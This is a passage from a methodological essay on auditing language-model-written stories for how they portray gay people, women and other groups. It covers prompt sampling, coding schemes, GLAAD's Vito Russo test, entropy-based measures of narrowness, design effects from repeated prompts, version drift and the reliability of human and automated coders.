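In such a design, the auditor uses logs to divide the prompt population into strata (subgroups sampled separately), then varies the group named in the prompts within each stratum. Eloundou and colleagues did something similar with users' names. A language model sorted about 11.4 million prompts into their 66 tasks, and the team kept up to 20,000 prompts per task so that common tasks would not dominate the sample. Only 30 percent of the prompts fitted any of the tasks, so strata specific enough to interpret may leave out much of what people ask.

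For the illustrative audit, the auditor could start with the fiction conversations from WildChat, which Gupta and colleagues have published as a separate dataset. The auditor would limit the number of prompts from any one user, remove personal details, select the workplace stories, and sort them by how much of the plot the user supplied. The auditor would then write three otherwise identical versions of each prompt, one unmarked, one with a gay protagonist, and one with a straight protagonist. The table shows invented results for the unmarked and gay versions.

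| Kind of request | Share of workplace requests | Identity conflict, gay protagonist | Identity conflict, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt for a new story | 30% | 45% | 1% |
| Detailed plot from the user | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| Continuation of the user's own text | 20% | 6% | 1% |

An audit limited to short prompts would report a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap is about 20 points when each kind of request is weighted by how common it is. The larger figure is accurate only for short prompts, which make up less than a third of the requests. In this example, the model has less room to add identity conflict when the user has already written the plot.

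The weights are reliable only if the log reflects how people use models now. WildChat's first release ended in 2024, and people may use newer models differently. OpenAI publishes figures up to the third quarter of 2026 on how topics vary by users' age and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. These could help an auditor judge how far a public log departs from current use.

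Many detailed prompts don't allow a controlled change. Making Meredith Lexington gay would contradict her romance with Andrew, and rewriting the romance would alter much more than one word. If the auditor drops such prompts, the remaining ones will be vaguer than what people send. Users who want gay characters may ask for different plots from those in the adapted prompts. The auditor should therefore also run a sample of these users' real requests unchanged, oversampling them because they are rare. Those stories can't isolate the effect of the word "gay", but they would show whether people who ask for gay characters get the variety they asked for.

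## What to code, and whether narrowness belongs to a story or to a set of stories

Researchers who audit model-written stories disagree about what to code. Those who follow the television tradition mostly code characters, while close readers examine whole plots and researchers who compare outputs statistically examine entire sets of texts. Anyone who works with real requests also has to code the prompts. Some of this disagreement disappears once researchers specify what they want to measure, because "how a model portrays gay people" can refer to at least three different quantities.

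### Frequency, role profile and casting

Frequency is a group's share of all characters, p(g). A role profile shows which roles members of the group get when they appear, p(r | g). Casting shows which group fills a given role, p(g | r). A role here can be a job, a part in the plot or a personality trait. Bayes' rule connects the three:

p(g | r) = p(r | g) p(g) / p(r)

The share of gay characters who are managers can be high while the share of managers who are gay is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of workplace stories has 2,000 characters, of whom 200 are managers, 40 are gay, and ten are both. A quarter of the gay characters are managers, compared with about 10 percent of the others, so the role profile favours gay characters. Yet only 5 percent of the managers are gay, so a reader who noticed only the managers would rarely meet a gay one.

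The prompt determines which of these an auditor can measure. Unmarked prompts can show frequency, but marked prompts can show only the role profile. Prompts that specify a role and leave the group open show casting, which the subordination ratio of Shieh and colleagues compares between two roles.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes the erasure of minorities and the stereotyping of those who do appear as two mechanisms of one tendency towards sameness. The two need separate codes, even though they may well have a common cause, because a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. They asked ten models for the opening of a story about a main character with a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations, and inferred gender from the character's name. Women typically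 made up from 65 to over 80 percent of a model's main characters. They were the main character in at least 80 percent of the stories for 35 occupations, and men were for five.

The order of the occupations, from the most male to the most female, still followed stereotypes. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and 0.54 with American labour statistics. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than they matched the statistics, but the difference in tau was never more than 0.12. Part of that difference may arise because the statistics group some occupations that the ratings keep apart. The safer conclusion is that the models added women to almost every occupation but left the order of the occupations much the same, which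 an auditor who recorded only frequency would have missed.

### Supplying the trait and observing the gender

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, studied casting with traits instead of jobs. Their dataset, StereoBias-Stories, contains 148,082 simple children's stories by five models. Some prompts set no conditions. Others required one, two or six attributes from a list of 25 personality traits, such as aggressiveness, gossiping and empathy, and three kinds of ending. None of the prompts specified a character's gender. A program then counted gendered names and words in each story and calculated

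gap = male share of gendered references − female share

A gap of 0 means an even split. When no attribute was required, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, meaning that about 72 percent of the references were male. Traits that psychologists class as stereotypically feminine lowered its gap by 0.21, and stereotypically masculine ones raised it by 0.10. The gap moved in these directions for all of the five models except the smallest, whose stories also received the lowest ratings for quality. GPT-4o's stories still contained more male references than female ones when a feminine trait was required, because its starting gap was so large.

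The directions are more trustworthy than the sizes, because the published averages are hard to reconcile. For the largest DeepSeek model, the gap over all stories with one attribute is 0.15, but the figures for feminine and masculine traits work out to 0.16 and 0.53. If each attribute had about the same number of stories, the stories for the other four attributes would need to contain almost no male references to bring the average down to 0.15.

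Masoudian and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot identify which character has the trait. If a prompt asks for aggressiveness and the model writes about a boy who bullies two girls, most of the references may be female although the aggressor is male. The study therefore measures which gender a story refers to most when the prompt supplies a trait, which only approximates which gender gets the trait.

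Both studies tested GPT-4o, but with different prompts and coding units. Chen and colleagues counted one protagonist per story and found mostly female main characters. The other team counted every gendered word, including those for fathers, brothers and kings, and found mostly male references. A statement such as "this model over-represents women" therefore means little unless it includes the kind of prompt and the coding unit.

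### Four changes to the codebook

A codebook for television needs four changes before coders can use it on model-written stories.

Most importantly, coders have to record whether the prompt or the model supplied each attribute, for designed prompts as much as for real requests. In one of the prompts that Shieh and colleagues used, an American software developer mentors a new employee. PaLM 2 wrote about John, who mentors an Indian employee called Priya, and Priya is grateful for his help. John's nationality, his job and the mentoring came from the prompt, and the model added both names, Priya's nationality and her gratitude.

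*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) builds this separation into a collection of 25,920 film synopses in English and French. One set of fields records what the prompt specified, such as the genre and the protagonist's gender. Another records each character's gender, occupation, traits and role as they appear in the synopsis. The two sets conflict in the published example, where the prompt specifies a male protagonist but the synopsis follows Colette Dumont, a female spy at the court of Louis XV. Either the model didn't follow the instruction or the paper shows the wrong prompt, and readers can notice the problem only because they can see both records. Coders therefore need to record whether each attribute came from the prompt, was added by the model, or contradicts the prompt.

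Another change is to add codes for refusal, avoidance and identities that coders cannot determine. The code for refusal can come from the work on image generators. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) distinguishes hard refusals, in which the model states that it will not answer, from soft ones, in which it deflects or starts a conversation about the request. When models had to complete a single sentence for users with a stated identity, soft refusals made up about 98 percent of the failures. A search only for phrases like "I cannot" would have missed nearly all of them.

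Stories that leave out the requested identity need their own code. Among the English texts that Devinney and colleagues read closely for the nonbinary category, only a fifth had a main character who was both named and described as nonbinary or trans, and in nearly half the character was neither named nor described that way. If a user asks for a story about a gay employee and gets one about Sam handling a late delivery, with no mention of Sam's sexuality, the model may have avoided the subject, or it may have written the kind of ordinary story that these audits find too rarely. Coders should enter "requested identity absent" and wait to interpret it until they can compare many stories.

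For unmarked prompts, coders need a value for characters whose identity the story does not reveal. They can use the rule from *2026 Where We Are in Film* (2026), a report by GLAAD, an advocacy organisation that monitors LGBTQ characters in American films. GLAAD's researchers rely on what the film shows, such as a partner, an expressed attraction or an explicit statement, and disregard the source novel and the actor's life. Even so, three of the 112 LGBTQ characters they counted have an undefined sexual orientation. The proportion will be much higher in short stories, and coders should not record these characters as straight.

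The codebook also has to keep the coding units separate. Gratitude is coded for a single character, and one grateful employee is unobjectionable. In Shieh and colleagues' workplace scenarios, a character called Priya fills the subordinate role 490 times and never the dominant role. They object to this pattern, which is visible only across many stories. The table shows how an auditor could divide the codes for the illustrative audit.

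| Unit | What the auditor records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Identity, role and plot supplied by the user | "Gay", "employee", a project due on Friday |
| Character | Identity and the evidence for it, job, traits, who acts and who receives help | A gay accountant; he mentions his husband; he finds the error himself |
| Story | Refusal or avoidance, main topic, ending | Complete story; work task; the client accepts the report |
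| Set | Shares of each code, spread over topics, repeated names and phrases | 20 percent of the stories are about a work task |

The last change is an open category, where coders describe anything striking that has no code. In the illustrative audit, they would use it to record the manager who thanks the employee for his courage. The auditor might review the entries after every hundred stories and write a new code when something recurs. Döring and colleagues similarly took their categories from earlier research and then refined them on example images.

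Coders who add a code after noticing a pattern in the marked stories may look for it only there, so they have to go back over the unmarked stories as well. The pattern may also have appeared in those marked stories by chance. To check, an auditor of a language model can generate new stories with the same prompts and see whether the managers in them are just as grateful.

### Whether identity is all there is to a character

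Media critics already have a test for characters who have no personality apart from their identity. GLAAD named it after Vito Russo, a film historian and one of its founders. A film passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It has an identifiably lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer character.
2. Sexual orientation or gender identity does not solely or predominantly define that character.
3. Removing the character would have a significant effect on the plot.
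4. The character's story is not outwardly offensive.

Of the 46 films from 2025 in which GLAAD found LGBTQ characters, 36 passed. GLAAD regards this as a minimum standard.

The second condition is the most useful for auditing stories. GLAAD explains it by asking whether the character has the kinds of traits that usually distinguish straight characters from one another. A coder could list everything the story reveals about the gay employee that does not depend on his being gay, such as a fear of public speaking. If the list is empty, the story defines him only by his sexuality. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem, in which the tested model's replies about minority groups emphasised diversity and equity so strongly that the groups' other characteristics were hard to see.

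The first and third conditions are informative mainly for prompts that don't specify a character's group. If a user asks for a story about "a gay employee", the story will nearly always have an identifiable gay character who matters to the plot.

GLAAD added the fourth condition in 2022. Its *2024 Studio Responsibility Index* (2024) explains that films such as *Zoolander 2* and *CHiPS* had passed the original test because their LGBTQ characters were important to the plot, although GLAAD found the characters' stories objectionable. An auditor who improves a codebook in this way should recode the earlier stories so that pass rates before and after the change are comparable.

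GLAAD applies the test to one film at a time, so the test can't detect sameness across films. All 36 films could have passed even if every one had been a drama about coming out.

### Why one story cannot be narrow

A single story can contain a stereotype, but it is only meaningful to call portrayals narrow across a set of stories, where the plots could have differed. Narrowness concerns range, and a single story has only one main plot, whoever it is about.

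Narrowness belongs to a set of stories, not to a single story. If an employee in one story has no qualities except being gay, he is a flat character, which the second condition of the Vito Russo test already covers. A set of stories can have flat characters without being narrow. For example, a thousand stories could define the employee by his sexuality but have plots ranging from a custody hearing to a disastrous wedding speech. A set can also be narrow without flat characters, if the employee has hobbies, debts and a sense of humour but goes to the same meeting with human resources in every story.

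Researchers do not always distinguish stereotyping from uniformity. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "homogeneity bias" for overly uniform descriptions of a group, and one of its examples is that stories about Chinese people mention kung fu. A recurring detail is good evidence of a stereotype but weaker evidence of uniformity, because the stories could differ in every other respect. The survey also cites psychological research suggesting that people become less biased when a group is presented as diverse. If so, a narrow set of stories could do harm even if every portrayal in it is favourable.

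Thennal D K and Hatzel found that the newest models converge on a generic narrative that is close to individual human stories but lacks the variety found across many human authors. A critic who compared a single model story with a single human one might therefore find nothing to object to.

### Measuring spread

An auditor who wants to show narrowness therefore needs a measure of how widely a group's stories spread over the available topics. Entropy, which Nguyen and colleagues used for roles, is one such measure. Converting the entropy H from bits into an effective number of topics makes it easier to interpret:

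N = 2^H

N is 4 if four topics are equally common and 1 if every story has the same topic. If four topics have uneven shares, N is between 1 and 4 and gives the number of equally common topics that would produce the same spread.

In GLAAD's figures, the 46 films with LGBTQ characters consisted of 20 dramas, 14 comedies, seven horror films, and five action, science fiction or fantasy films, with no animated or family films. Their effective number of genres is 3.5, compared with 4.7 for the other 179 films. By this measure, the films with LGBTQ characters had a narrower range of genres, though a sample as small as 46 films tends to make the range look slightly narrower than it is.

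### Different without being narrower

The same calculation gives a less expected answer for the illustrative audit. Suppose the auditor repeats the audit with another model and gets the following results, which are also invented.

| Main topic | Stories about gay employees | Unmarked stories |
|---|---|---|
| Identity conflict | 50% | 2% |
| Work task | 20% | 38% |
| Career | 10% | 25% |
| Colleagues | 10% | 25% |
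| Family | 10% | 10% |
| Entropy | 1.96 bits | 1.98 bits |
| Effective number of topics | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The topic divergence is about 0.27 bits, where 1 would mean no topics in common. Half of the stories about gay employees have identity conflict as their topic, which hardly occurs in the unmarked stories. The two sets differ a great deal, but neither is narrower by the effective number of topics, which is 3.9 in both. Identity conflict leaves fewer of the marked stories for other topics, but the unmarked stories almost never use it, so in practice they have only four topics. With the invented figures that illustrated topic divergence earlier, the stories about gay employees would be the broader set, with 4.2 effective topics against 3.6.

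Ghosal and colleagues looked for both narrow portrayals and othering, but topic divergence tests only whether the narratives differ. A significant divergence in an ordinary setting such as an office supports a claim of othering. To support a claim of narrowness as well, the researchers would need to report the spread of topics within each group, which they could calculate from the topic distributions they already have.

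### Looking inside the topics

The effective number depends on how finely the codebook divides the topics, so a value of 3.9 in both sets does not rule out narrow portrayals either. If coders split identity conflict into five equally common kinds, such as rejection by a client and gossip in the canteen, and left the other topics whole, the effective number would rise to 8.7 for the marked stories and only 4.1 for the unmarked ones. The stories about gay employees would then seem to have about twice the range. A researcher interested in discrimination could easily produce this result by accident, by paying closer attention to some stories than to others. The codebook should divide all the topics about equally finely, and the auditor should fix the divisions before seeing the results.

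Variety within topics is the most promising place to look for narrowness. Suppose that coders also record the plot of each story. Stories about work, careers, colleagues and family turn out to spread evenly over eight plots per topic, whether or not the employee is gay. In the stories about identity conflict, 80 percent have the plot in which the employee waits quietly until a manager resolves the matter, and four other plots share the rest equally. The entropy of topics and plots together is

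H(topic, plot) = H(topic) + Σ p(t) H(plot | t),

where p(t) is the share of the group's stories with topic t, and H(plot | t) is the entropy of the plots within that topic. With these invented figures, the effective number of plots is about 16 for stories about gay employees and 31 for unmarked stories. The topics had the same spread, but the range of plots is about half as large, because half of the marked stories fall into the topic with the least variety.

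This result would justify calling the portrayal narrow if the eight plots in the other topics are as distinct from one another as the five kinds of identity conflict. The auditor could check this without the codebook by measuring how similar the stories are, as Lee and colleagues did for short texts about racial groups. The auditor should compare stories within the same topic, because two stories about a late report will resemble each other more than either resembles a story about a wedding. A similarity score for the whole set would therefore partly measure the mix of topics again. If stories about gay employees with late reports are also more alike than other stories about late reports, the narrowness extends beyond identity conflict.

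Roles can be narrow even when plots are not. The gay employee might take part in all eight plots about a work task and be the one who needs help each time. Coders can find this only if they record who acts and who receives help. The auditor can then calculate the spread of roles the same way as the spread of topics.

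## How many prompts and stories to sample, and how uncertain the result is

Every percentage in an audit is an estimate from a sample, and auditors disagree about how to build the sample. A model can generate another thousand stories overnight, but a person has to write and check each new prompt, so many audits use few prompts and many stories. The more closely stories from the same prompt resemble one another, the less the extra stories make up for having few prompts.

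### Constructed weeks and whole seasons

*The Effectiveness of Random, Consecutive Day and Constructed Week Sampling* (Riffe, Aust and Lacy, 1993) tested sampling methods on a daily newspaper whose local coverage varied with the day of the week. The paper carried an average of 15.2 local stories an issue, but nearly 25 on Sundays and fewer than 10 on Saturdays. Coders had counted the local stories in all 182 issues over six months, so the researchers could compare each sample with the true average. They drew 20 samples of seven random days, 20 of seven consecutive days, and 20 constructed weeks, each consisting of a randomly chosen Monday, a randomly chosen Tuesday and so on.

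| How the seven issues were chosen | Range of the 20 sample averages | Samples within two standard errors of the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed week | 3.8 stories | 100% |
| Random days | 7.8 stories | 95% |
| Consecutive days | 8.3 stories | 85% |

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a random sample. A run of seven consecutive days includes every weekday, just as a constructed week does, so its poor results come from taking all the issues from the same week. Runs of up to 28 days did no better on this test, although the test gets stricter as samples grow. Riffe and his co-authors concluded that one constructed week can represent six months of a newspaper and that two should be enough for a year, but they tested only one newspaper and one kind of count.

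Lacy, Riffe and colleagues (2001), in *Sample Size for Newspaper Content Analysis in Multi-Year Studies*, extended the test to five years of the *Lansing State Journal*. They recommend nine constructed weeks, and a tenth if the standard deviation of a count is more than half its average. Results for online news were less consistent. *The Efficiency of Constructed Week Sampling for Content Analysis of Online News* (2007) reports that a news aggregator required two to five constructed weeks. *An Exploration of Sample Sizes for Content Analysis* (2010) reports that six random days were enough for a year of the *New York Times* website. The right sample size depends on how much the content varies, so no single number works for every medium.

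For findings about characters in a television series, *Identification and Adoption of Themes in The Big Bang Theory Sitcom* cites a recommendation to code seven episodes per season. Timmermans and Van den Bulck (2018), in *Casual Sexual Scripts on the Screen*, coded 200 episodes of nine series. They included the first and last episode of every season they examined, following the advice of Manganello, Franzini and Jordan (2008) in *Sampling television programs for content analysis of sex on TV*, because sexual behaviour is most likely in those episodes. This gives researchers more scenes to analyse, but it will overstate how common such scenes are in a whole season unless they give those episodes less weight. Similarly, an auditor who chooses prompts likely to produce identity conflict will overstate how common it is in a model's stories unless those prompts are given less weight.

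### Why stories from one prompt count for less

Stories written by a model are nested. Each story comes from one prompt, several prompts may describe the same scenario, and all the prompts go to one version of a model on a particular date. Twenty-five stories from one prompt are more like 25 consecutive issues of a daily newspaper than 25 issues scattered over a year, because the same wording influences all of them.

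The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in a code that lies between prompts. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the code, and 1 if all the stories from a prompt always get the same code. The design effect shows how much the resemblance reduces the value of the sample:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of stories per prompt. Dividing the total number of stories by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated stories that would give the same precision.

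Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the illustrative audit. For a topic that appears in half of the stories, the rates for individual prompts then typically lie about 27 percentage points above or below the average. With 25 stories per prompt, D is 8.2, so the 1,000 marked stories give about as much precision as 122 unrelated ones. The table compares this design with others, using the same invented correlation. The margin of error is for 95 percent confidence.

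| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Total stories | Effective sample size | Margin of error at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 | 8.9 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 133 | 8.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Generating 40 times as many stories from the same prompts hardly reduces the margin of error, because the effective sample size can't exceed 133, the number of prompts divided by ρ. Spreading the original 1,000 stories over 200 prompts nearly halves the margin.

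Many repeats of each prompt can make sense if an auditor only wants to know how a model responds to these 40 prompts. The choice of prompts then adds no sampling error, and 1,000 stories give a margin of about 3 points at most. The 9-point margin applies to conclusions about the whole prompt population, and even that is too small if the 40 prompts are not a fair sample of it, for example because one person wrote them all in the same style. No formula can correct for this, which is a good reason to draw prompts from real requests.

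Forty prompts may also contain less variety than the number suggests. Suppose that the auditor wrote eight scenarios and worded each in five ways, and that 20 percent of the variation lies between scenarios and 10 percent between wordings of the same scenario. The effective sample size n is then

1/n = ρ(s)/S + ρ(w)/W + (1 − ρ(s) − ρ(w))/N,

where S, W and N are the numbers of scenarios, wordings and stories, and ρ(s) and ρ(w) are the two shares of variation. The result is about 35, with a margin of 16 points. A new scenario is therefore worth considerably more than another paraphrase of an old one.

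These margins are for a single percentage. The illustrative audit compares two, and its matched prompts make the comparison more precise. A prompt about a Friday deadline probably produces many stories about work tasks whether or not it includes the word "gay", and this shared effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. If both rates are near 50 percent, the margin for the difference would be about 12.5 points with unrelated sets of prompts, but about 6.5 points with matched prompts whose rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.8. Matching helps less with identity conflict, which almost never occurs in the unmarked stories. But the gap for identity conflict in the invented figures was 44 points, so a margin of 9 points would not change the conclusion.

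The best number of stories per prompt depends on cost:

m = √[(c(p)/c(s)) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here c(p) is the cost of adding a prompt, and c(s) is the cost of generating and coding a story. If a prompt costs ten times as much as a story and ρ is 0.3, the auditor should generate about five stories per prompt, or about 15 if a prompt costs 100 times as much. Generating many stories per prompt is efficient only when prompts are very expensive or their wording makes little difference.

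Auditors can estimate ρ from a pilot of perhaps 20 prompts with ten stories each. They can then calculate the uncertainty of the final results by repeatedly resampling prompts, keeping each prompt's stories together. This method also works for topic divergence and the effective number of topics. The permutation test that Ghosal and colleagues used appears to treat each text as independent, although each prompt supplied 100 texts. If so, their p-values overstate how certain the differences are for prompts they did not test.

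### Outcomes that never appear

An auditor may find no examples of something and want to know how common it could still be. If a feature is absent from n unrelated stories, the highest rate p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. For example, if none of the 1,000 unmarked stories in the illustrative audit includes a wheelchair user, the upper limit is 0.3 percent.

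Nesting makes this limit too low. With the effective sample size of 122, it rises to about 2.5 percent. But that sample size depends on ρ, which the auditor can't estimate for a feature that never appeared, because every story has the same code. In the worst case, the prompt's wording alone determines whether a wheelchair user appears, so the 40 prompts provide only 40 observations and the limit is about 7 percent. Auditors should report both the simple limit and the worst case.

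In the 500,000 stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, the word "lesbian" never described a character. The simple rule, three divided by the number of stories, gives an upper limit of six stories in a million. However, the stories came from only 100 prompts, so the worst-case limit for other prompts of the same kind is about 3 percent. Such descriptions are certainly almost absent from stories written from those 100 prompts.

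Rare outcomes are still the best reason to generate many stories. If a feature occurs in one story in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 unrelated stories for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With only a few hundred, the auditor would probably miss it, however well they chose the prompts.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write different bedtime stories for boys and girls. It used a crossed design, with prompts for every combination of 12 storyteller roles (such as mother, uncle or teacher), 35 family countries and two child genders (son or daughter). Each of 16 models wrote five stories per combination, for a total of 67,200.

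The prompts differed only in the storyteller, the country and the child's gender, and all set a length of 100 to 200 words. If a story was much too short or too long, the program retried up to three times. The researchers later removed refusals and failed outputs, which left 62,873 stories. To compare sons with daughters, they used the 62,711 stories from contexts (combinations of model, storyteller and country) that had at least one valid story about a son and one about a daughter.

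The researchers used published dictionaries to count words related to agency, such as initiative and assertiveness, and communion, which covers warmth and concern for others. They then fitted a model that compares the two sets of stories within each context:

log E[C(k,g)] = log L(k,g) + α(k) + θx(g)

Here C is the number of matching words in context k for a child of gender g, and L is the total length of those stories. The term α(k) accounts for effects specific to the context, and x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. The adjusted difference between sons and daughters on the log scale is therefore 2θ.

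| Kind of word | Rate per 1,000 words, daughters | Rate per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

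The largest percentage, for career words, is the least informative because these words appeared only 320 times in the whole collection. The difference in agency is well established but too small for a parent to notice in one story. It amounts to about two extra agency words in every five 150-word stories for sons.

The researchers combined the differences in agency and communion into one score, which is positive when the balance shifts towards agency for sons. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10 in the five rounds, even though each round contained up to 840 stories. Someone who ran only one round could therefore have reported either a clear shift or almost none. The difference in agency words alone was positive in some rounds and negative in others. The five combined scores average about 0.08, plus or minus roughly 0.04, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to chance.

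The researchers excluded the smallest model from these comparisons because it produced too few valid stories. The combined score was positive for each of the other 15 models in all five rounds. Over all rounds, it was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and smallest for Mistral 7B, whose score could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the models, agency words were more common for sons and communion words for daughters, with every storyteller and every country. The difference in agency ranged from 0.4 percent for families from the Philippines to about 16 percent for those from Iran. Some combinations of model and country showed the reverse pattern.

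The storyteller's gender hardly affected the results for agency or communion, but it mattered more for sociability. Stories for sons contained about 11 percent fewer sociability words than stories for daughters when the storyteller was a woman, and 18 percent fewer when the storyteller was a man.

To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers resampled whole contexts, which kept the repeats together. The interval for the difference in agency runs from about 7.8 to 9.3 percent. It covers variation between storytellers and countries, but not between wordings, because there was only one prompt template. It also treats the models as fixed, so it doesn't extend to other models.

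The word counts are also only a rough guide to what happens in the stories, because they cover all the characters and a story for a son need not have a male hero. Three people compared 50 matched pairs of stories, and their judgements of communion agreed fairly well with the counts (a correlation of 0.67). For agency the correlation was only 0.25, which is too weak to rule out chance with 50 pairs. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the vocabulary differs for sons and daughters, but much weaker evidence that sons hear about more active heroes.

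In a separate experiment with a small Llama model, the researchers could read the child's gender from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. They then replaced part of that activity with activity from a prompt about a child of the other gender. This changed the agency and communion words no more than a random disturbance of the same size did, so the experiment did not locate the cause of the difference.

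### How earlier audits divided their stories

The table separates the number of wordings from the number of versions of each wording, such as versions that name different countries.

| Audit | Wordings | Versions of each wording | Stories or texts per version from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieh and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ghosal and colleagues, each setting | About 6 | About 31 identities | 100 |
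| Gillespie | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Rettberg and Wigers | 1 | 236 nationalities | 50 |
| Muthukumarana and colleagues | 1 | 840 combinations of child, storyteller and country | 5 |

Shieh's team has the best basis for conclusions about American everyday stories in general, because its prompts cover 50 scenarios. With far fewer repeats, the team could have measured common outcomes almost as precisely, but it would have missed many rare names and words. The bedtime study provides the best evidence that a difference persists across countries and storytellers, but almost none about whether it persists when a parent words the request differently. The researchers could have tested this without generating more stories by writing 20 or 30 templates and randomly assigning one to each pair of storyteller and country, using the same template for sons and daughters.

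### How much wording and temperature matter

The evidence on wording suggests that using a single template is risky. Sedaghat Payam's comparison indicates that the exact prompt affects the plot a good deal, so the within-prompt correlation for plots is unlikely to be near zero. The correlation may be lower for other codes, such as the gender scores that Lum and colleagues calculated for realistic tasks.

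Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring method. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite an earlier paper of their own, which found that simple scoring rules and language models acting as judges can give different estimates of prompt sensitivity. For instance, if the model copies a word from the prompt, the score from a word-counting program may change even though a reader would see the same plot. Auditors should therefore estimate ρ separately for each code, using the same coding method as in the main audit.

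At a temperature of zero, a model writes nearly the same story each time it is given a prompt, so ρ is close to 1 and repeats add almost no information. Higher temperatures add variation within each prompt, which lowers ρ and makes repeats more informative. Ghosal's team used a temperature of 0.7 and Muthukumarana's used 0.85. In the earlier example of three continuations, the quarrel would have a probability of about 5 percent at 0.7 and 8 percent at 0.85.

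Thennal D K and Hatzel found, though, that a higher temperature does little to reduce sameness. To describe what users receive, an auditor should use the product's default temperature and repeat part of the audit at another setting to see whether the conclusions change.

### Settings to record

Another team can repeat an audit only if it knows what the model received. Auditors should save the complete text of every request, including the system instructions, along with the temperature, the length limit and the date. In the bedtime study, the main text describes a request for one main character and a clear moral lesson, but the template in the appendix mentions neither. Perhaps those instructions were in another part of the request. Auditors should save retries too. In this study, each retry included a message about the length of the previous attempt, so some stories came from a different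 prompt.

A model's name is often not enough to identify it. Muthukumarana and colleagues list the exact identifier of each model. One identifier, "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", includes a date, while "mistral-nemo:latest" refers to whichever version is newest when someone runs the program. For open-weight models, auditors should save the model file or a digital fingerprint of it, and record any compression. Ghosal's team ran Llama 3.3 with its numbers rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and someone who runs the uncompressed model may get somewhat different stories.

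"Default settings" is also an incomplete description. Shieh's team used each model's 2023 defaults, which nobody can now recover unless the team or the companies recorded them.

### Version drift and repeat audits

Version drift is a change in a model's behaviour as its developer updates it. Newspapers change in a similar way. Staff reporters wrote an average of 30.2 stories per issue of the *Lansing State Journal* in 1990 but 10.7 in 1991, probably because the paper cut staff and used fewer part-time reporters. An estimate based on 1990 alone would have been accurate for that year but poor for the next four. Lacy and colleagues warn that sampling every second year could miss an unusual year.

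Drift can also distort a single audit. If the auditor generates all the marked stories in one week and all the unmarked ones in the next, a model update in between will look like an effect of the word "gay". Generating the stories in random order prevents this, because an update then affects both conditions about equally. The auditor can also check for a sudden change by spreading the work over several days and recording when each story was generated.

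To find out whether a model has improved, auditors should repeat the audit with the same prompts. Suppose each round of the illustrative audit uses 200 prompts with five stories each, and about half of the stories have the topic of interest. With new prompts in the second round, the margin of error for the change between rounds would be about 6.5 points, so a fall from 50 to 45 percent could easily be chance. With the same prompts, and a correlation of 0.8 between their rates in the two rounds, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the fall would be statistically significant.

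If auditors reuse public prompts, a developer could train a model to do well on those prompts without changing how it responds to others. Auditors can add new prompts in each round and compare results on the old and new sets. They can also rerun the old prompts on a saved open-weight model that has not changed. If its results change too, the cause lies in the auditor's procedure. If the automated coder is responsible, the auditor can recode the saved stories from both rounds with the same version of the coder.

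## Who codes the stories, and what agreement between coders shows

Auditors disagree about who should assign the codes. Television studies have traditionally used trained people. Some researchers want coders from the group that the stories portray, because they may notice a slight or a stock character that others miss. Many large audits use a language model. Using the same version of an automated coder in every round of an audit keeps its errors constant but does not remove them.

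The main reason to automate coding is the amount of reading. The bedtime study by Muthukumarana and colleagues kept 62,873 stories, and at two minutes a story, one person would need about a year of full-time work to code them once. *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis* (Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues, 2025), a guide for communication researchers, describes a test by González-Bustamante in which GPT-4 coded 1,000 Spanish tweets for toxicity in about 14 minutes, nearly 30 times as fast as human coders. Models can also use background knowledge that the people checking them lack. In another study the guide cites, GPT-3.5 correctly classified a search about a local politician's relationship status as political, which every human coder had missed.

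Whoever codes the stories, the auditor needs evidence that the codes describe the stories rather than the coder's habits. The usual evidence is agreement between independent coders, but agreement is hard to interpret when what they are coding for is rare.

### Agreement on a rare trope

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines the coefficient that content analysts use most:

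α = 1 − D(o)/D(e)

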